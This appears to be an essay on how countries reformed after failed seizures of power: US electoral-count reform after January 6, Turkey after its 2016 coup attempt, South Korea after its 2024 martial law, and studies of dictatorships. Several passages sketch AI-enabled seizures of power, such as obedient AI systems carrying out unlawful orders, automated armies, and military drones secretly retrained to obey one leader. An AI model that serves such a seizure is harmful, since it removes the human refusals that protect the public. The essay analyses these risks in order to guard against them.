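Congress first used the new rules to count the votes of the 2024 election. Harris presided over the count and announced that Trump had defeated her by 312 electoral votes to 226. Ballotpedia's *Counting of electoral votes (January 6, 2025)* reports that nobody objected to any state's votes. Police had fenced off the Capitol, CBS News reported, but nobody tried to disrupt the session. Two weeks later Trump took office and pardoned most of the people convicted over the 2021 riot.

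The 2024 election showed that states and Congress can follow the Electoral Count Reform Act when nobody resists it. Governors sent certificates in the new form and electors met on the new date. But Harris had conceded the election, and no rival slates arrived. Nobody tested the limits on the vice president, the higher threshold for objections or the rules on state legislatures. The Congressional Research Service noted in December 2024 that no candidate had yet used the fast route through the courts.

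The lack of objections in 2025 is weak evidence that the higher threshold works. In 2001 and 2017, when an objection needed only one signature from each house, House Democrats tried to object to Republican victories but found no senator to sign. In 2025 nobody tried. Jamie Raskin, a Democratic representative who had tried to object in 2017, told Politico that the 2021 attack had ended the old habit of making technical objections. If he is right, the change came partly from how Democrats saw the attack, and the new law may have had little to do with it. The lack of objections also doesn't show what Republicans would have done if Harris had won.

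Taking part in the 2020 plan did not disqualify people from being nominated as electors in 2024 either. As of October 2024, the Republican elector lists included 14 people who had volunteered for the unauthorized slates, 13 of them in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Nevada, which Trump went on to win. Spain, by contrast, permanently barred the leaders of its coup from the army.

The count of January 2029 could be a much harder test. If JD Vance is still vice president, he will be expected to preside, and he may be a candidate himself. In a 2024 television interview, Vance said that in Pence's place he would have told states such as Pennsylvania and Georgia to send several slates of electors, so that Congress could fight over them. The Act now forbids much of that, since only a certified slate counts. It is unclear whether Vance would follow the Act, or how quickly others in the chamber could respond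 if he did not.

### Routes the Act leaves open

The most common criticism of the Act is that it blocks only the method Trump's lawyers tried. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, called fixing the old law necessary but "no substitute for broader national safeguards". In his Senate testimony, Norman Eisen, a former ethics lawyer in the Obama White House, cited an article by Laurence Tribe, Erwin Chemerinsky and Dennis Aftergut whose headline said the senators' proposal "doesn't go far enough".

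Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that supported the bill, reasonably replies that the Act also restrains state officials who try to disregard results. It requires them to appoint electors on election day and makes Congress accept the courts' decisions. No governor certified the wrong candidate in 2020, and no legislature used the "failed election" clause to replace the voters' choice, even though Trump's allies urged legislators to appoint their own electors. The Act therefore closes some related routes that plotters had only started to explore, whereas the airport shoe rule addressed only the method that had just been used.

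But the Act covers only presidential elections, and only the weeks between election day and January 6. A state legislature can still change its method of appointing electors before election day, even to choosing them itself, because the Constitution lets legislatures decide. The Act has no effect on who may register to vote, how officials count ballots, or whether a president sends troops to a city during an election. It also would not stop someone who held the Capitol by force, with soldiers or drones.

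Closing a late route can also make earlier ones more attractive. Congress must now accept the governor's certificate, so a plotter gains more by influencing the count that the certificate records. In 2022, before the Act passed, local officials in Otero County, New Mexico, and Cochise County, Arizona, refused to certify election results until courts ordered them to. A few officials were enough to cause each dispute, but judges resolved it before it could affect the state's result.

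Disputes over election administration have continued since Trump returned to office. In March 2025 he issued an executive order seeking to require documentary proof of citizenship from people using the federal voter registration form. Federal judges blocked that requirement, largely because the Constitution gives control of elections to the states and Congress, not the president. The Justice Department also sued many states for their full voter lists. In January 2026 FBI agents searched an election office in Fulton County, Georgia, and took ballots from the 2020 election.

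The administration says these steps protect against fraud and illegal voting, while its critics fear that it is collecting material to dispute future results. The 2022 Act does not yet apply, because all of these disputes concern what happens before a governor signs a certificate. It could apply later if federal officials claimed that a state's voter list was full of ineligible voters and a losing candidate used that claim to ask the special court to change the certificate. The judges would have at most a few weeks to examine the claim.

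The Act doesn't apply to the congressional elections of November 2026. Under the Constitution, each house judges the elections of its own members, so a narrow majority could refuse to seat the winner of a disputed race. A party that did this in enough races could keep control of the House, which would help it in any later vote on a president's electors.

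## Who gains from a failed seizure: Turkey, South Korea and the wider record

In Spain and the United States, the plotters were out of power by the time legislators wrote the main reforms. But a failed attempt can also leave a leader in office who already wanted more power and now has an excuse to take it. After Turkey's failed coup of July 2016, the president governed under a state of emergency for two years and won a new constitution that gave him powers he had long sought. The opposite happened in South Korea after the president himself sent soldiers against parliament in December 2024 and failed. Political scientists have compared what followed more than a hundred other failed coups, mostly in dictatorships.

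### Turkey after July 2016

On the evening of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish armed forces blocked the bridges over the Bosphorus in Istanbul, seized the state broadcaster and bombed the parliament building in Ankara. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared on television by video call to a presenter's phone and asked people to go out into the streets. Large crowds did, most senior commanders refused to join the coup, and it collapsed by morning. About 250 people died, not counting the plotters. The government blamed the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States who had once been Erdoğan's ally. Gülen denied any part in it.

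All four parties in parliament condemned the coup the next day, so a joint response was possible, but the government chose to act alone. It declared a state of emergency on 20 July, and parliament approved it on 21 July. The Venice Commission (2016), a panel of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe, reports that on the same day Turkey gave notice that it was departing from some of its human rights obligations. The emergency allowed the cabinet, chaired by Erdoğan, to issue decrees with the force of law.

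Parliament renewed the emergency seven times, until July 2018, and the reasons for it widened. The Venice Commission noted that the second renewal followed a terrorist attack on New Year's Eve, although that attack had nothing to do with the coup.

Spain charged 33 people after its coup attempt. War on the Rocks' *When Failed Coups Strengthen Leaders* reports that Turkey eventually detained 160,000 people and arrested 77,000, including thousands from the police, the armed forces, the civil service and the judiciary. Emergency decrees dismissed more than 125,000 public employees and closed 15 universities and over 1,000 associations and foundations. The authorities suspended 2,745 judges and prosecutors the day after the coup attempt. Nobody could have investigated that many people overnight, so officials had probably drawn up lists beforehand.

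The government had a serious argument for moving fast. Armed men inside the state had just bombed parliament, and the government believed they belonged to a secret network whose other members were still in their posts. Investigating those members one by one could take years, and the network might strike again in the meantime. The pro-government newspaper Yeni Şafak's *State of Emergency/Public Services Commission* describes the decrees as the start of a legal struggle that let the state investigate the organization's members and intervene in its structure. Spain's experience gives this argument some support, since Tejero and Torres Rojas each planned a coup, kept their careers and tried again.

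The Venice Commission accepted much of this in its *Opinion on Emergency Decree Laws Nos. 667-676* (2016), agreeing that Turkey had faced a dangerous armed conspiracy and had good reasons to declare an emergency. According to the Council of Europe's summary, *Turkey had good reasons to declare the state of emergency*, the Commission objected that the government then dismissed civil servants when it could have suspended them, and dissolved associations when it could have put them under temporary state control. Lists attached to the decrees named tens of thousands of people without giving evidence about any of them.

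Suspending officers and judges instead of dismissing them would have protected the state just as well in the short run, because they would have had no troops to command or cases to hear. It would also have been easier to undo. In 2017 Turkey set up a commission to review the dismissals. By the time it finished in 2023, it had accepted about 18,000 of roughly 127,000 applications, or about one in seven. Some of the successful applicants had waited more than five years.

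The evidence behind the prosecutions was often weak. Turkish courts convicted many people largely on evidence that they had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app that the authorities linked to Gülen's followers. In late 2017 prosecutors admitted they had wrongly listed more than 11,000 phone numbers as belonging to users of the app. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Turkey had violated the rights of a teacher convicted mainly on such evidence.

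That episode suggests a risk in Forethought's advice that AI companies log how people use powerful models. Such logs could help investigators trace an AI-enabled coup. But a surviving leader could also use them to treat everyone who had used the plotters' system as a suspect, and few citizens could prove that their questions had been innocent.

The government used the decrees against people with no visible connection to the coup. It dismissed hundreds of academics who had signed a January 2016 petition against military operations in Kurdish towns. A September 2016 decree let it replace elected mayors, and it did so mainly in the south-east, against the pro-Kurdish party. In a later opinion on local government, reported in the Council of Europe's *Turkey*, the Venice Commission again accepted that extraordinary measures were needed but found that the authorities had interpreted their powers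 too broadly.

Judges did little to stop this. The authorities arrested two members of the Constitutional Court soon after the coup attempt. In October 2016 the court ruled that it could not review emergency decrees, abandoning its precedent from the 1990s. The Venice Commission thought the constitution's rules for declaring an emergency appeared to meet common European standards, but the people who should have enforced those rules were themselves at risk of dismissal.

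Some of the decrees resembled Spain's reforms under Serra, because they increased civilian control of the armed forces. They put the army, navy and air force under the defence ministry and moved the gendarmerie, a military police force, to the interior ministry. They replaced the military academies with a new university under the defence ministry, and let the president give orders directly to the commander of each force. Unlike Muammar Gaddafi in Libya, Erdoğan did not weaken the armed forces to protect himself. *War on the Rocks* points out that Turkey later intervened in Syria and Iraq while its arms industry kept growing.

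### The referendum of 2017

The longest-lasting change was to the constitution. The amendments abolished the office of prime minister and made the president head of government. They let the president appoint ministers without parliament's approval and issue decrees on many subjects. They also gave the president more influence over the board that appoints and disciplines judges.

In January 2017 parliament passed the amendments with 339 votes, nine more than it needed to call a referendum. Both leaders of the pro-Kurdish party, the third largest in parliament, were in jail. Turks voted on 16 April, with the emergency still in force, and 51.4% approved the changes. During the count, the electoral board decided to accept ballots without the official stamp. The opposition called for a recount of 37% of the votes, according to the academic blog Democratic Erosion (2026). The new rules could let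 Erdoğan restart his term limits and stay in power until 2029, according to the same source.

A month earlier, the Venice Commission had urged voters' representatives to reconsider the amendments. Its *Turkey* (2017) called them a "dangerous step backwards" for democracy and warned of a "personal regime". The commission thought they removed necessary checks and balances and could therefore produce an authoritarian presidency. It had supported replacing the existing constitution, which dated from the end of military rule in 1982, through an open process that included the opposition. The commission also recorded that it had offered Turkey help with drafting, which the government did not take up.

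In its *Press release of the Ministry of Justice on the Venice Commission's report*, the Turkish Ministry of Justice rejected the opinion as biased. It complained that the rapporteurs had sent a draft only five days after their visit of 20–21 February, too soon to assess such large changes fairly, and accused them of relying on people hostile to Turkey. Since a 2007 reform, voters had elected the president directly, while a prime minister with a separate mandate ran the government. The government argued that a single executive would prevent the two from blocking each other and spare Turkey weak coalitions.

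That argument was older than the coup attempt, and so was Erdoğan's wish for a stronger presidency. *Democratic Erosion* notes that people worried about freedom of expression and the media in Turkey before 2016. In May 2016, two months before the coup attempt, parliament lifted the immunity of many deputies, which made the later arrests possible. Turkey's move away from democracy therefore began before the coup attempt.

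The failed coup probably helped the constitutional amendments pass. Erdoğan's party lacked the votes to call a referendum alone, and the leader of a smaller nationalist party offered his support only in October 2016. A swing of 1.5 percentage points would have defeated the amendments. In Kingdon's terms, the window opened when Erdoğan's side had a finished proposal and its opponents had leaders in jail and newspapers shut down. A ready solution, which Kingdon's theory treats as an advantage for reformers, can also help a leader who wants more power.

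### South Korea, where the president was the plotter

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in a televised speech, claiming that the opposition contained "anti-state forces" sympathetic to North Korea. Soldiers flew to the National Assembly by helicopter and tried to enter the chamber. *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence* (Regan, Seo and Bae, 2026) describes how citizens, legislators and parliamentary staff barricaded the entrances while television showed the scene live. Some legislators climbed the walls to get in.

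The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members demands it. The Assembly has 300 seats, so the legislators needed 151 votes. About two and a half hours after the declaration, all 190 members who had reached the chamber voted to end martial law, including 18 from Yoon's own party. Yoon waited more than three hours to comply.

Poor preparation was only part of the reason Yoon failed. Teams of soldiers had orders to arrest the Speaker and the leaders of both main parties, and other troops had occupied the election commission. The Constitutional Court later said the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens had resisted and soldiers and police had carried out their orders passively. Forethought's concern about obedient AI applies directly here, because AI systems might have carried out the same orders without hesitating.

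The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, a week after his party walked out of the first vote. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, and his main rival, Lee Jae Myung, won the presidential election in June.

### What South Korea's new martial law rules forbid

Kwon Hyangyeop, a legislator from Lee's Democratic Party, introduced a bill to amend the Martial Law Act on 19 December 2024, only 16 days after the declaration. The Asia Business Daily's *Kwon Hyangyeop* lists its main provisions, which apply whenever a president declares martial law:

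- Nobody may restrict legislators' or Assembly staff's access to the Assembly, or interfere with its meetings.
- Soldiers and police may not enter the Assembly. International IDEA's *Government revises martial law rules to limit executive overreach* (2025) adds the exception, which is that the Speaker may approve their entry.
- The government must give the Assembly the minutes of the cabinet meeting that discussed the declaration.

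Each provision of the amendment responds to something Yoon did. His soldiers tried to enter the chamber, police blocked the gates, and he held a meeting that ministers later described as an announcement with no real deliberation. The Electoral Count Reform Act likewise addressed the details of a failed plan.

The two prohibitions would work differently against an attempt that relied on AI. The ban on entry names soldiers and police, so a president might argue that it doesn't cover a contractor's drones. The ban on interfering with meetings covers interference by anyone, using any method, so it would presumably apply to somebody who locked the building's electronic doors or disabled the voting system. Legislators who can't predict the next method do better with a rule that protects a function, such as the Assembly's ability to meet, than with one that names particular weapons or forces.

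Neither prohibition can physically stop a president who has decided to break the law. The president keeps the power to declare martial law and could still send troops somewhere other than the Assembly. But soldiers would know beforehand that an order to enter the building was illegal, and the Assembly would not have to argue about it while they were at the door.

The bill moved slowly at first. A subcommittee approved the ban on troops in April 2025, but according to The Asia Business Daily's *Martial Law Act Amendment Banning Military and Police Entry to National Assembly*, Yoon's party, which still chaired the defence committee, had abruptly cancelled a scheduled meeting of the full committee. The full committee approved the bill on 25 June, three weeks after Lee's election. The Assembly passed it on 3 July, seven months after Yoon declared martial law, and Lee promulgated it on 22 July.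 Legislators had written the limits while in opposition, but by the time the bill became law, it bound a president from their own party. Lee gave up little by accepting the limits, because any president who tried to block the Assembly after 2024 would have ruined himself anyway.

### The verdicts against Yoon

The Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment in February 2026 for leading an insurrection. His lawyers had argued that he acted against an opposition that kept impeaching officials and cutting budgets. The judges wrote that "one cannot steal a candle simply because one intends to read the Bible" (The Dong-Ilbo, *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection*, 2026), and treated his complaints about the opposition as motives that could not make the act lawful.

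The court also had to explain how a president could commit insurrection by using a power that the constitution gives him. It relied on Article 91 of the Criminal Act, which covers the use of force to make constitutional bodies unable to function. The judges said that a president who declares martial law to paralyze the Assembly falls under that article even if the declaration looks like an ordinary use of his authority. The case centered on the troops sent to the Assembly. This reasoning could matter more for future self-coups than the new rules on entry, because it applies to the purpose of an emergency measure, whatever its form.

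Kim Yong-hyun, the defence minister who had encouraged Yoon, received 30 years in prison. Koo reports in *Yoon Sentenced to Life in Prison for Spearheading Insurrection* that four other former military and police officials received between 3 and 18 years, and that the court acquitted two defendants for lack of evidence.

In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence, which is final. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that Yoon was convicted of violating ministers' right to deliberate on martial law, falsifying the official proclamation to hide this and then destroying it, and using his security service to resist arrest. On the night he declared martial law, he had called 11 ministers to his office and left out nine others or told them too late. At the time of the ruling, he was still appealing against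 the life sentence and against a 30-year sentence over drone flights towards North Korea. In the drone case, prosecutors accused him of raising tensions on purpose to create grounds for martial law, while his lawyers called the flights a response to North Korean balloons carrying rubbish.

These sentences are much harsher than those in Spain, but harsh sentences had not deterred Yoon. As a former chief prosecutor, he must have known what happened to the former dictator Chun Doo-hwan, who received a death sentence for insurrection in the same courtroom in 1996. An appeal court reduced it to life, and a president pardoned Chun the following year.

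### Constitutional change that has not passed

The Assembly can rewrite the Martial Law Act by a simple majority, but a later majority can rewrite it again. In May 2026 reformers tried to put stronger limits into the constitution. Under their draft, described in The Standard's *South Korea parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law*, a declaration would lapse immediately if the Assembly voted against it or failed to approve it within 48 hours.

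Martial law now continues until the president lifts it, even after the Assembly has voted to end it. Under the draft, it would end without any action by the president. More importantly, a president now gains by preventing a vote. If Yoon's soldiers had kept enough legislators out of the chamber in 2024, martial law would have remained in force. Under the draft it would have expired after two days, so a blockade would have worked against him.

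The amendment needed 191 votes in an Assembly that then had 286 members. Yoon's former party boycotted the session, which left too few members for a valid vote, and the Speaker gave up. The May draft would also have added the Gwangju uprising of 1980, which Chun's soldiers crushed, to the constitution's preamble, and that may have made it harder for conservatives to support. In July 2026 a new Speaker, Cho Jung-sik, proposed to prepare another constitutional amendment in 2027 (Ryu and Choi, 2026, *Korea's national assembly speaker proposes constitutional amendment on martial law*).

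South Korean soldiers still lack clear rules for refusing illegal orders. In June 2026 the defence ministry told the Assembly that it was reviewing ways to let soldiers question doubtful orders and refuse some of them (Hwang 2026, *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?*). Spain had freed its soldiers from any duty to obey criminal orders in 1978, three years before its coup attempt. South Korea's soldiers were half-hearted even without such a rule, so the rule isn't strictly necessary, but a country should not want to depend on their reluctance again.

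### What failed coups do to dictatorships

Turkey and South Korea are only two cases, and most coup attempts happen in dictatorships. The most detailed study of what dictators do after surviving one is by Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin (2023), who examined whether a failed coup leads to "personalism", meaning that one leader takes control of decisions and appointments at the expense of allies. Their sample covers dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010 and includes 139 failed coups.

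Their measure of personalism runs from 0 to 1 and combines eight indicators. Four concern the security forces, including whether the dictator has a guard loyal only to him and promotes officers for loyalty. The other four concern the ruling party, including whether he alone chooses its executive committee.

A dictator's score rose by an average of 0.06 in years when the dictator survived a coup attempt, more than six times the average rise of 0.009 in years without one. A statistical model predicts a score of about 0.37 just before a failed coup and 0.50 two years later, an increase of 36%. Most of the rise came in those two years. Over longer periods the effect was weaker and only marginally statistically significant.

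Dictators who face coups may differ from those who don't, so Timoneda and his co-authors also built a comparison group. They matched 23 leaders who had survived a coup attempt with a weighted mixture of leaders, drawn from a pool of 39, who had faced a successful coup but no failed one. Twelve months after the failed coup, the survivors scored 0.06 higher than the comparison group. This method assumes that a coup's success depends a good deal on luck. The Journal of Politics Blog's *The Morning After* partly supports that assumption, listing bad weather and poor network connections among the causes of failure. But if stronger dictators are also more likely to survive, part of the gap reflects the strength they already had.

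Timoneda and his co-authors think a failed coup helps a dictator because it reveals who is loyal. People who had hidden their views had to choose a side, so the dictator knows whom to remove. Allies who stayed out have seen that a rival faction might replace them, which gives them a reason to accept a stronger leader. Everyone else has seen the most serious threat to the dictator fail. Consistent with this, failed assassination attempts and the outbreak of civil wars, which reveal less about insiders' loyalties, did not lead to a comparable rise in personalism. The rise after failed coups was concentrated in the security forces, where the coups had come from, and it remained when the researchers left purges out of the measure.

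This happened quickly in Sierra Leone. On 23 March 1971 soldiers attacked the home of Siaka Stevens, the prime minister, and the army's commander announced a coup on the radio. After it failed, Stevens brought in 200 to 300 troops from Guinea to protect him. Eleven days after the attack he proposed a new paramilitary force. In April he had parliament approve a republican constitution that politicians had debated since the 1960s, then amended it to make himself executive president. His personalism score rose from 0.25 to 0.59. As in Turkey, the leader used the crisis to pass an existing constitutional proposal in a form that suited him.

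Stevens depended on other people for all of this. He had to borrow Guinean soldiers, recruit men for the new force and find foreign instructors to train them, and he paid the soldiers who had stayed loyal to accept disarmament. A leader with a supply of AI-controlled weapons could skip most of these steps. Purges would also weaken the army less. Replacing disloyal pilots normally takes years, but AI systems might take over their work within weeks.

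Other studies examine what happens to particular groups after a failed coup. One found that failed coups lead dictators to purge their cabinets, especially high-ranking ministers and those in strategic posts. These ministers are the best placed to restrain or replace the leader. Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues, who carried out a replication of the study, describe a dataset of more than 23,000 ministers in 115 autocracies between 1967 and 2016.

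Purges seem to help dictators stay in power. Easton and Siverson (2018) found in *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état* that authoritarian leaders who punished plotters more severely tended to stay in power longer, while changes in military spending made no difference. This may be partly because a dictator must already be fairly secure to purge widely. A companion article, *The Urge to Purge*, forecast that Erdoğan would probably remain in office until 2026. He won presidential elections in 2018 and 2023, the second for a term that runs until 2028.

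Ordinary citizens suffer too. In *Deterring threats and settling scores*, Curtice and Arnon (2020) studied violations of "physical integrity rights" (killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment) from 1980 to 2015. They argue that governments repress after any coup to deter their enemies, and that they retaliate for longer when the coup fails. Leaders who survive a coup may suspect that some plotters remain hidden, as Turkey's government did, whereas leaders who take power in one know whom they have beaten.

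In 2016 Thyne and Powell, who compile the coup dataset, reported that failed coups could promote democracy, because frightened leaders might share power to remove the grievances behind the attempt. A later study of African cases, which Powell also co-wrote, cast doubt on that result and suggested that a failed coup mostly pushes a country further along the path it was already on. Spain, which was becoming more democratic before 1981, and Turkey, which was becoming less so before 2016, both fit this pattern.

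### Whether the findings apply to democracies

These studies are not a reason to expect the same result in an established democracy. Dictators in Timoneda's sample gained power because the threat of a coup was the main restraint on them, and a failed coup made that threat less believable. Democratic leaders are also restrained by elections and courts, which a failed coup does not directly weaken.

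Easton and Siverson found such a difference. Purging after a failed coup did not help democratic leaders stay in office longer. *Differences matter*, a study of coups and repression between 1960 and 2010, also concludes that the effects vary by regime type, though it deals mainly with successful coups.

The comparison is less reassuring for countries between democracy and dictatorship. V-Dem, a research project that rates democracies, already classed Turkey as an autocracy with elections before the coup attempt. Erdoğan could purge judges because he had weakened the institutions that might have protected them. A leader in a stronger democracy would have to overcome those institutions first. Even there, a failed coup gives the leader some of the same advantages as a dictator, including identifiable enemies, public sympathy and a reason to act quickly.

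Leaders' responses may depend as much on the kind of threat as on the kind of state. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, separated the risk of a popular revolution from the risk of a coup by insiders. They estimated both risks from factors such as a leader's health and compared them with later changes in political institutions. Leaders who mainly feared the public tended to liberalize, while those who mainly feared insiders tended to tighten their control. An AI-enabled seizure needs few people and would probably come from generals, officials or company executives. If the pattern holds, leaders who fear such a seizure would concentrate power before anybody attempted one.

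In *Democracy's "Near Misses"*, Ginsburg and Huq (2018) studied democracies that came close to collapse and recovered. They first tried to identify such cases with numerical ratings of democracy, but the ratings conflicted, so they chose three for close study: Finland in 1930, Colombia in 2010 and Sri Lanka in 2015. In each they credit people who did not depend directly on a majority of voters, including party leaders, judges and civil servants.

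Colombia's Constitutional Court, for example, stopped a referendum that would have let President Álvaro Uribe seek a third term. In Finland, conservative politicians who had sympathized with the far-right Lapua Movement turned against it. The state banned the movement in 1932 under a law that its supporters had demanded for use against communists. Emergency powers can thus be used by people their authors did not have in mind.

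Ginsburg and Huq chose countries where democracy survived, so we cannot learn from their cases how often judges and officials fail to protect it. Turkey also had judges, but the government suspended thousands of them in a day. Colombia's judges faced a popular president, but public opinion would have been much harder to resist if he had just survived an attack on the state.

### Who writes the reform

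The person who would use emergency powers has an interest in making them broad. This suggests that reform limits power when someone other than the intended user of those powers writes it. The table applies this hypothesis to five failed attempts to seize power.

| Attempt | Who tried to seize power | Who wrote the main reforms | Effect on the executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 1971 | Army officers | The prime minister | Much stronger |
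| Spain, 1981 | Army and Civil Guard officers | The elected government, with parliament | Stronger over the army |
| Turkey, 2016 | Part of the armed forces | The president's cabinet, then his party and its allies | Much stronger |
| United States, 2021 | The president | Congress | Vice president weaker, president's emergency powers unchanged |
| South Korea, 2024 | The president | The National Assembly | Somewhat weaker |

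The hypothesis fits these cases fairly well. Leaders wrote the reforms in Sierra Leone and Turkey and became much more powerful, while legislatures wrote them in the United States and South Korea and the executive gained nothing.

A separate body limits a leader's power only if its members can refuse without losing their jobs or their freedom. In Turkey, parliament passed the 2017 constitutional amendments and voters approved them, so formally neither the president nor his cabinet had the last word. But the president's party led the majority in parliament, some opponents were in jail, and the campaign took place under emergency rule.

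Spain is a difficult case for a different reason. Its government wrote reforms that increased its own control over the army, and these reforms made democracy safer. Judging the reforms only by whether they weakened the executive would count one of the best outcomes as a failure. Spain seems to have been protected because the prime minister gained new authority over soldiers but no new power over courts, newspapers or elections.

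Leaders also sometimes accept limits on themselves. After Sri Lanka's president Mahinda Rajapaksa lost the 2015 election, his successor, Maithripala Sirisena, backed an amendment that reduced the president's powers. In 2018 Sirisena tried to dissolve parliament early, and the Supreme Court stopped him, relying partly on that amendment. A new government repealed most of the amendment in 2020, after Rajapaksa's brother had become president. South Korea's Democratic Party likewise drafted limits in opposition and passed them in government. In both countries, the politicians had committed to the limits before they held the power being limited, and breaking that promise so soon after the crisis would have been embarrassing.

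Five cases are too few to show whether who writes a reform affects how well it limits power. A country with a strong legislature is more likely to let it write the reform, and also more likely to end up with a reform that limits power, so an independent author could be a sign of strong institutions and have little effect of its own. A better test would be to record who drafted the first security laws after each failed coup in Powell and Thyne's dataset, then compare countries that had similar institutions before the coup.

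The table also suggests that who writes the new rules after a failed attempt depends largely on who the plotter was. When soldiers try to overthrow a leader and fail, the leader is still in office and has public sympathy. When a leader attempts a self-coup and fails, the leader's opponents usually take charge. A failed AI-enabled seizure by a company executive, a general or a group of outsiders would therefore leave the drafting to the head of government, who might respond by nationalizing the company's models or demanding military AI that obeys the head of government alone. A failed self-coup would more often lead to limits on the executive. But a head of state with an automated army is the plotter least likely to fail, so the failures most likely to lead to reform may also be the rarest.

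A surviving leader might not need a new law. Turkey's decrees appeared in the official gazette with the names of the people they dismissed, so lawyers and the Venice Commission could read them. An order to retrain a fleet of drones to put the president's commands first could stay secret, and officials might describe it as a security update to remove the plotters' influence. Legislators could require in advance that any change to whom military AI obeys expire unless they approve it, as South Korea's draft amendment would do with martial law. To enforce this, they would need inspectors who could check the systems and whom the leader could not dismiss.

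## Whether a failed attempt would be recognized as one

Television networks showed the attack on the Capitol live on January 6, 2021, and many of the rioters filmed themselves. Investigators had a date, a place and hundreds of suspects, yet Americans still disagree about what the attack was. Most AI-enabled attempts would leave less visible evidence, so agreement about them could be even harder to reach.

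### The dispute over January 6

The Cline Center, a research institute at the University of Illinois, keeps a registry of 975 coups, attempted coups and conspiracies since 1945. Unlike Powell and Thyne's dataset, it includes plots that the authorities foiled and cases where the plotters held no post in the state. Its staff check each event against five criteria. Someone must have started it, the target must have real control over national policy, and the threat to the target's power must be credible. The means must be illegal or irregular, and the effort must be organized.

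Two days after the January 6 attack, Cline Center staff could confirm only three of the five criteria for a coup, the center's director, Scott Althaus, said in *Political scientist looks back on event at the U.S. Capitol* (Ciciora, 2022). They did not yet know whether anyone had organized the attack beforehand, or whether the rioters wanted to change who governed rather than only disrupt Congress. By late January, videos, court documents and the participants' own words had convinced them of both. The Cline Center (2021) then called the attack an "attempted dissident coup", meaning one by a small group of discontented people.

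According to PolitiFact, the center also said it would add the label of attempted self-coup if there were clear evidence that the executive branch had taken part in the attack. In December 2022, after a House committee had heard numerous witnesses under oath, the center concluded that Trump had been actively involved and added that label in *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022).

Other scholars could accept these facts and still not call the storming of the Capitol a coup. The Cline Center acknowledges that some definitions require the plotters to hold government posts, and that scholars who use those definitions might class it as an insurgency or civil conflict. Powell and Thyne's definition also requires an attempt to remove the chief executive, and here the chief executive was trying to stay in office.

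Some critics reject the facts as well. Julie Kelly, a writer who has long defended the rioters, calls January 6 a "four-hour protest" and denies that Trump incited violence. In *Resurrection of the Insurrection*, she also disputes the accounts of police deaths. For the fifth anniversary, PBS collected remarks from conservative broadcasters who mocked the word "insurrection". Critics often point out that prosecutors charged nobody with the crime of insurrection. Juries did convict leaders of the Oath Keepers and the far-right Proud Boys of seditious conspiracy.

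No court or legislature settled Trump's part in the January 6 attack. The Senate voted 57 to 43 to convict him of incitement in February 2021, ten votes short of the required two-thirds. A special counsel later charged him over his efforts to overturn the election, but dropped the case before trial after Trump won in 2024. Trump's critics and defenders can both quote his speech that morning. He told the crowd to go to the Capitol and promised "I'll be there with you" (Mascaro, 2026, *Fifth anniversary of the Jan. 6 attack brings fresh division*), but he also told them to protest "peacefully".

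### How opinion moved

A year after the January 6 attack, 72% of Americans thought the people involved had been threatening democracy, according to a poll reported in *Majority of Americans think Jan. 6 attack threatened democracy* (Shepherd, 2022). Americans agreed much less on what to call the attack. In January 2023, 67% of Democrats but only 14% of Republicans called it an insurrection (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Jan. 6*, 2023). The changes below come from polls by UMass Amherst, the University of Maryland with the *Washington Post*, and CBS News in *4 years later, Republicans' disapproval of Jan. 6 attack continues to soften*.

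| View | Group | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack was an insurrection (UMass Amherst) | All adults | 48% (April 2021) | 41% (January 2023) |
| Strongly disapprove of the attack (CBS News) | Republicans | 51% (January 2021) | 30% (December 2024) |
| Biden's election was legitimate (University of Maryland) | Republicans | 39% (December 2021) | 31% (December 2023) |
| Biden's election was legitimate (University of Maryland) | Democrats | 94% (December 2021) | 91% (December 2023) |

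A Monmouth University poll also found that half as many Republicans called January 6 an "insurrection" in 2023 as in 2021, while Democrats and independents hardly changed their views, according to The New Civil Rights Movement's *Half as Many Republicans Call Jan. 6 an ‘Insurrection’ Compared to 2021* (2023).

Most of the sworn testimony became public in 2022. It made the Cline Center more confident in its classification, but Republican voters moved the other way. Even so, a large majority of Americans, including many Republicans, still disapproved of the attack in December 2024. In an earlier CBS News poll, both parties described the day as a protest that went too far. Most Democrats also called it an attempt to overthrow the government, while nearly half of Republicans believed that the police had been encouraging the protest, at least in part. People agreed that a crowd had broken into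 the Capitol but disagreed about what it wanted and who was responsible.

### The pardons

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump granted clemency to everyone charged over the January 6 attack, calling the prosecutions "a grave national injustice" in his proclamation. By then, prosecutors had charged nearly 1,600 people and convicted at least 1,270, about 42% of them of felonies (Grayer and Cohen 2026, *The political divide over January 6 is only deepening*). The government dropped the roughly 300 cases still pending. Vance had said that Trump shouldn't pardon violent offenders, but the clemency covered them too. The Justice Department soon pushed out or reassigned many of the prosecutors.

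The official account of the attack thus changed with the government, as the fate of Sanjurjo's conspirators had in Spain in 1934. In January 2026 former members of the House committee held an unofficial hearing to repeat their findings. The Proud Boys planned to march to the Capitol the same day with their former leader, Enrique Tarrio, whom Trump had released from a 22-year sentence. Barry Loudermilk, a Republican congressman, was leading a counter-inquiry and called the original one a "partisan exercise".

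Congress could not agree on where to hang a plaque honouring the police who defended the Capitol on January 6, 2021. It ordered the plaque in 2022, but the Speaker's office said in January 2026 that the law was "not implementable". The Senate then voted to display it, and staff mounted it in a basement hallway in March. The Daily Beast's *Dems Reveal Plot to Eternally Shame Trump* reports that a Democratic congressman wants to move it to where tourists can see it.

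Yet the Electoral Count Reform Act became law in the middle of this dispute. Its sponsors needed colleagues to agree that the 1887 Act was dangerously vague, and a senator could accept that while believing Trump had done nothing wrong. People who disagree about an attempt can therefore still agree to fix the weakness it exposed, provided the reform deals with nothing else.

### What people would have to agree on

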